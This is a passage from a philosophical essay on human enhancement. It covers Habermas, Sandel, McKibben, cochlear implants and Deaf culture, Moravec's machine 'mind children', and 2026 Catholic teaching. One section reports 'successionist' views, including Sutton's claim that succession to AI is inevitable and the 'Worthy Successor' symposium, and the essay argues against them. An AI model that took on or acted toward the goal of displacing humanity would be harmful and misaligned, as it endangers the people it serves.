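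The contrast between genes and upbringing is also less sharp than Habermas's argument requires. A child who hears only Mandarin until she is ten can never choose a different first language, and nobody asks for her consent. Agar argued in *Liberal Eugenics* that if parents may produce a trait by changing a child's surroundings, they may generally also produce it by changing her genes.

Another of Habermas's arguments avoids these difficulties. He pointed out that parents cannot know how any trait will fit into a life that has not begun, and that even a mild physical handicap might turn out to be an advantage. This is a modest reason for caution about small changes, but a much better one for caution about radical enhancement, which would determine whom a child could talk to, marry and understand. A daughter who disliked her musical talent could live among people who did not care about music,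 but one designed to think far faster than her parents could not choose to live at their pace.

### Sandel on accepting children as given

Michael Sandel, a political philosopher at Harvard who served on the President's Council with Kass, thought Habermas had missed what was wrong with designing children. In *The Case Against Perfection*, a 2004 essay that he expanded into a book in 2007, he argued that the practice would be objectionable even if it did nothing to limit children's freedom. In his view, parents' love needs both to accept the child as she is and to try to improve her. Parents who only accept her may neglect her, while parents who only try to improve her may make her feel that their love depends on results. Sandel borrowed the phrase "openness to the unbidden" from the theologian William F. May to describe what parents learn by having a child they did not choose. He feared that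 parents who chose their children's traits would lose this openness.

The marketing of embryo tests gives Sandel's worry some support. Mother Jones (2026) describes advertisements on the New York subway that read "Have your best baby" and direct passengers to PickYourBaby.com. They are a clear example of the attitude Sandel disliked. But an advertisement is poor evidence of how parents will treat a child once she is born, and the children born after such tests are still too few and too young for anyone to know.

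The philosopher Frances Kamm replied that people can be choosy before they love someone without loving that person conditionally afterwards. A man may hope to meet a woman who is witty and likes mountains, but once he loves his wife, he doesn't leave her when he meets someone wittier. Parents might similarly choose an embryo for its prospects and then love the child they have. Kamm's comparison seems right for many parents. It is less reassuring about a couple who paid $200,000 for intelligence and had a child who struggled at school, because they would not have received what they paid for.

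Sandel accepted that ambitious parents already push their children with tutors and training camps, but he thought this was a reason to worry about the pushing rather than to approve of genetic enhancement.

### McKibben on limits

The environmental writer Bill McKibben begins *Enough* (2003) with a marathon he ran. He argues that finishing the race means something because his body resists, and that a runner whose parents had engineered her for endurance would never know how much of the effort was hers. He also argues that modern life, in freeing people from the village, the church and the extended family over the past five centuries, has taken away much of what gave their lives meaning and left them to find it as individuals. If engineers can now design the individual as well, McKibben thinks, people will have no source of meaning left.

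An achievement has to be difficult for someone, but that does not mean people need the particular limits they have now. In 1800, more than four in ten of the world's children died before they were five. Parents had always faced this limit, and traditions of prayer and mourning had grown up around it. Hardly anyone thinks that family life lost its meaning when child deaths became much less common.

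McKibben's argument works better against changes to motivation than against changes to ability. A student who could raise her patience with a dial might finish a difficult book without ever wanting to give up, and she would learn less about herself from finishing it than someone who had been tempted to stop. A student who could read faster could still challenge herself by picking a harder book.

Only some of these objections apply to adults who transform themselves. Habermas's does not, because the adult is her own designer, though it would apply to any children who inherited the changes. Sandel's point about parental love does not apply to a woman who changes only her own body, though he also criticised athletes who rely on drugs. Kass's argument about long life does apply to her. So does McKibben's about limits, although she would know what she had added and when.

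Neither Habermas nor Sandel says much about the parents of an enhanced adult. Those parents may have spent twenty years getting to know a daughter who, after the treatment, finds their conversation unbearably slow. She would not have wronged them merely by changing, since children are entitled to outgrow their parents, but they would still have lost her company.

### Cochlear implants and Deaf culture

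Parents of deaf children have already had to make a similar choice about cochlear implants, which change what a child can do and the community she is likely to join. An implant turns sound into electrical signals that stimulate the auditory nerve. In 1990 the US Food and Drug Administration approved implants for deaf children aged two and over. Many Deaf people were appalled, and the National Association of the Deaf condemned the decision in 1991. (The capitalized "Deaf" refers to people who share a sign language and its culture, not to everyone with severe hearing loss.)

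Critics, including the psychologist Harlan Lane, doubted that implants would enable children born deaf to master speech. They feared that implanted children would be at home with neither hearing people nor Deaf people. They also warned that sign languages and Deaf culture could die out if most deaf children received implants.

The first prediction was too pessimistic. John Niparko and colleagues followed 188 children who received implants before age five. In 2010 they reported that the children's spoken language had improved faster over three years than expected from their earlier scores, and that those implanted before 18 months had done best. On average, the children with implants still lagged behind hearing children. Results also vary widely, and a child whose implant works badly and who has not learned to sign may start school without a full command of any language.

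The evidence on identity is reassuring but thin. In 2009 Irene Leigh and colleagues compared 28 deaf adolescents with cochlear implants and 29 without. Those with implants identified more with hearing culture and the others more with Deaf culture, but the groups did not differ in loneliness, self-esteem or satisfaction with life. Unhappier teenagers may have been less willing to take part.

It is not yet clear whether the prediction about Deaf culture will come true. In 2004 the linguist Trevor Johnston warned that cochlear implants, falling numbers of deaf children and genetic testing threatened the survival of Auslan, the sign language of Australia's Deaf community. In the 2021 census, more than 16,000 people said they used Auslan at home, over a third more than in 2016. But many of them can hear, and Auslan may not support the same community if its users are hearing people who learned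 it as a second language.

Children do not always have to choose between the two inheritances. Kathryn Davidson and colleagues found in 2014 that five children with cochlear implants, whose Deaf parents had signed to them from birth, had English about as good as that of hearing children with Deaf parents. In 2017, however, Ann Geers and colleagues found that among 97 children with implants, more than 70 per cent of those whose families had not signed reached normal levels of spoken language, compared with 39 per cent of those whose families had signed for at least three years. Some families may have kept signing because their children were slow to speak, in which case signing did not cause the delay.

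Protecting a cultural inheritance can conflict with leaving children's traits to chance. In 2002 an American newspaper reported that a Deaf couple, Sharon Duchesneau and Candy McCullough, had chosen a sperm donor with five generations of deafness in his family because they wanted a deaf child who would share their culture. Sandel opens his book with this case, and by his standards the couple were too eager to choose their child's traits. But they wanted to pass on a language and a way of life, which is what people who worry about lost inheritance usually want parents to do.

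The comparison between cochlear implants and radical enhancement fails in an important way. More than nine in ten deaf children have hearing parents, so an implant usually brings a child closer to her family. She would have learned Deaf culture from schools and friends, not her parents. Radical enhancement would distance her from her parents and nearly everyone else. An implanted child can also switch the device off and learn to sign at any age, while someone designed to think a thousand times faster might be unable to undo it.

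Hearing children of Deaf parents may be a closer parallel, because they have an ability their parents lack. Most grow up signing, and many interpret for their parents from an early age. Few would say that being able to hear stopped them from recognising their parents as their own. This suggests that families can survive large differences in what their members can perceive. But Deaf parents can discuss anything their hearing children can, in a language as rich as English. An interpreter could not help parents whose child had thoughts too complex for them to understand in any language.

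### Migration and mass literacy

People have broken with their inheritance many times before. In 2006, Rubén Rumbaut and colleagues found that only about one in twenty Mexican Americans in Southern California with no foreign-born grandparents spoke Spanish very well, even though the region has more Spanish speakers than almost anywhere else in the United States. Families usually stayed together as they lost the language, but a grandmother who spoke no English might barely be able to talk with her great-grandchildren.

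The spread of literacy has ended traditions too. Around 1820 about one adult in eight could read, and now nearly seven in eight can. Albert Lord, in *The Singer of Tales* (1960), described Yugoslav singers, most of them illiterate, who composed epics while they performed. One of them, Avdo Međedović, dictated a poem of more than 12,000 lines in 1935. Lord thought the art died once singers began to memorise songs from books, because they came to think of a song as a fixed text to repeat correctly. The loss of their art was real, even though almost nobody would give up literacy to get it back, and people who had never heard the singers could not know what they had lost.

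Hillis tried to reassure Joy that people would merge with machines only gradually. Whether gradual change helps depends on what one is afraid of losing. Mutual recognition between parents and children depends largely on speed. As a crude illustration, suppose that parents and children can share their lives comfortably if their abilities differ by no more than 20 points on some scale, and that people will eventually rise by 200. If the rise is spread evenly over ten generations, no parent need lose touch with a child, but if it happens in one, every parent may.

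Cultural inheritance depends more on how much people change in total than on how fast they change. After ten generations of slow change, people would be as far from Shakespeare as if they had changed overnight. If they lived for 300 years, all ten generations might be alive at the same time, with a gap of 180 points between the oldest and the youngest unless the older ones kept upgrading themselves.

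Radical enhancement might also differ in kind. Migrants and new readers still had bodies that got hungry, parents who grew old and lives that ended. Their descendants can study and recover much of what was lost. Someone who no longer aged could presumably understand Psalm 90, which gives human beings seventy or eighty years, just as a reader who has never been to war can understand the *Iliad*. But taking part in a practice requires more than understanding it. An uploaded person who felt no hunger could obey the rules of Ramadan without finding them hard, and the difficulty is part of what believers share. She might still be able to share it if her simulated body could get hungry. So a transformation would be a new kind of break only if it removed some experience that the old practices rely on, and many proposed enhancements, including a better memory, would not do that.

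### Machines as children

Hans Moravec hoped that machines would carry on the human inheritance even if human beings did not. The Futurist quotes his view that intelligent machines will grow from people, learn their skills and share their values, and "can be viewed as children of our minds". In *Mind Children*, Moravec argued that human beings already depend on a growing body of knowledge stored outside their genes, in nervous systems, libraries and computers. Once machines could think and act as people do, they could continue this cultural evolution on their own, and human DNA would no longer be needed. His 1989 essay *After Life* treats this as a liberation in which culture escapes its "limiting Darwinian roots" and advances much faster.

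Joy wrote that the robots "would in no sense be our children", because a robotic existence would not resemble a human one in any way we understand. He was writing about people who had moved their minds into machines, while Moravec meant machines that engineers would build and teach. If Joy was right about former human beings, though, his point applies even more strongly to machines that had never been human.

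Moravec's case for seeing machines as our descendants rests on culture, not biology. Today's language models partly support it, since they learn from an enormous quantity of human writing and can explain a Talmudic argument or compose a passable sonnet. But a library also contains our culture, and that does not make it our descendant. A machine may be able to describe a mourning ritual well, but whether it can take part in one may depend on whether it feels anything. Moravec also assumed that machines would share people's values, which developers do not yet know how to guarantee.

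There is no mutual recognition between humans and the machines described as their children. Parents do not love a child because she is a worthy continuation of their culture, and they do not stop if she disappoints them. People who call a machine their child because it is so impressive are using a standard that loving parents do not apply.

Even if machines were our children, they would not be entitled to displace us. Most parents hope their children will outlive them, but they don't expect their children to displace them while they are still alive. Courts generally refuse to let a murderer inherit from his victim, even if he is the victim's son.

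### The successionists and their critics

People who would welcome machines as humanity's successors have become more visible since 2025, and their critics call the view "successionism". Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning (training a system by rewarding it for good results), had said earlier that succession to AI was inevitable and that "we should not resist", a line quoted in Truthdig's *Team Human vs. Team Posthuman*. In a September 2025 podcast interview with Dwarkesh Patel, he gave four reasons: no government or organisation speaks for humanity as a whole, researchers will eventually work out how intelligence works, they will not stop at the human level, and the most intelligent beings will gain resources and power over time. He added that people could choose whether to regard these beings as offspring to be proud of or as strangers to be horrified by.

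Sutton's first reason explains why succession would be hard to prevent, but none of his reasons shows that it would be good. People still go to the doctor even though death has been inevitable for everyone so far. His remark about choice is also too simple, because parents cannot turn a stranger into their son by deciding to be proud of him. They have to raise him or at least have some other tie to him.

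In the same month, believers in succession met at the New York Academy of Sciences. *The people who want AI to replace humanity* (Samuel, 2026) describes their invitation-only symposium on building a "Worthy Successor", an AI so far beyond human beings that people would want it to replace them. Brad Carson, a former congressman, told the audience that he wanted AI to remain a tool for human flourishing. The organiser, Dan Faggella, called Carson brave and said this was probably the only room in the country where most people disagreed with him. If Faggella was right, successionists are still a very small minority, though some may be in a position to act on their views.

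Others in the industry seem to expect biological descent to end without machines replacing humans. Spinney (2026), in *Are ‘mind children’ the future of reproduction?*, recounts a Silicon Valley dinner party at which the host told his guests, all of whom worked in AI, that theirs was the last generation that would need to think about having children biologically, because they could upload themselves instead. The story comes from a guest's paraphrase, so it may be embellished. Still, it is close to what Kass feared, since the host apparently saw living indefinitely as an alternative to having children.

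Critics have tried to explain why such views appeal to people. *The Memetics of AI Successionism*, an online essay, suggests that people who follow AI find both its progress and its dangers painful to think about, and that an ideology presenting humanity's replacement as heroic, desirable or inevitable is likely to spread because it relieves this discomfort. The explanation is plausible, especially for people whose careers depend on building the machines. But it does not show that successionists are mistaken, and they could reply that their opponents take comfort in believing humans are irreplaceable.

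A reader's comment on *Alignment and succession*, another online essay, presents a harder challenge. The commenter argues that whatever makes human life valuable, perhaps happiness or understanding, something else might have more of it, and replacing people might then be for the best. The commenter accepts that many forms of succession would plainly be bad and that people should think very carefully before doing anything irreversible, but thinks it is too early to rule out all of them.

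The challenge succeeds against anyone who wants only to maximise happiness or understanding. Most people do not think this way about those they love. A father who learned that another child would be happier than his daughter would have no reason to exchange her for that child. Cohen's defence of keeping what one already has supports the same answer. His defence would not make it wrong for machines to exist alongside people and enjoy whatever they can.

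### Recent Catholic teaching

Sigal Samuel, who wrote the article on the symposium, also discussed successionism on the Vox podcast The Gray Area. The podcast's notes describe successionism as borrowing old religious ideas about salvation and transcendence. The Catholic Church, which has its own teaching on both, addressed AI and transhumanism in two documents in 2026.

The Vatican's *Encyclical Letter “Magnifica Humanitas” of Pope Leo XIV* (2026) is about protecting the human person in the age of artificial intelligence. Leo XIV signed it on 15 May, the 135th anniversary of *Rerum Novarum*, in which Leo XIII defended the rights of workers during the industrial revolution. The date was almost certainly deliberate, since Leo XIV has said that he took his name partly because AI amounts to another industrial revolution, with new dangers for human dignity, justice and labour.

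The International Theological Commission's *Quo vadis, humanitas?* (2026) discusses transhumanism at length. Leo approved its publication, but it has less authority than an encyclical. Zeale's *Vatican releases document on Christian anthropology and the future of humanity* describes the Commission as a body that advises the Vatican's office for doctrine.

The Commission distinguishes transhumanism from posthumanism. It defines transhumanism much as transhumanists do, but calls the hope of immortality through technology naive and arrogant. It defines posthumanism as a school of thought that denies there is any human form worth preserving and treats the boundary between people and machines as fluid. The Commission regards this posthumanism, which differs from Bostrom's hopes for posthumans, as a form of escapism.

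The Commission mainly objects that both movements forget that a human being is "first and foremost a child". Each of us begins as a gift that others receive and care for, not as our own product, and the Commission holds that we become free through that early dependence. It would prefer society to spend less effort on planning a transhuman future and more on giving families the money and conditions they need to raise children. It also argues that each person needs to belong to a people, with its land, language and customs, even if they are critical of it.

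A transhumanist could accept much of this. An adult who extends her life was still once a child, and may be grateful to the people who raised her. But she would dispute that being grateful for a gift means she must not alter it. The Commission does not object to every break with what one inherits. It does not ask people to resign themselves to every limitation, and it says that they may give new form to nature as long as they respect its laws. It also notes that people have always enriched their identities by marrying, migrating, learning languages and adopting new customs.

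On disability, the Commission comes close to what many Deaf people said about implants. It holds that a disability can become an inseparable part of who someone is and an occasion for "good, wisdom and beauty", though it does not think God directly wills congenital disabilities. It admits the subject is delicate and needs much more thought. This view would give a parent deciding about an implant little practical guidance, but it might make her slower to assume that a deaf child's life is a problem to solve.

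The Commission also remarks that transhumanist manifestos seldom mention prayer, which it regards as trust in someone beyond oneself. This view of prayer explains its objection to transhumanism. Christians themselves hope for eternal life and a share in God's own nature, a more radical transformation than anything Kurzweil has promised, but the Commission holds that people cannot achieve this by their own efforts and need a saving relationship rather than "an evolutionary leap". Someone who does not believe in God has no reason to accept that contrast, and some believers do not accept it either. Members of the Mormon Transhumanist Association, founded in 2006, think technology may be one of the means God has given people to become more like him.
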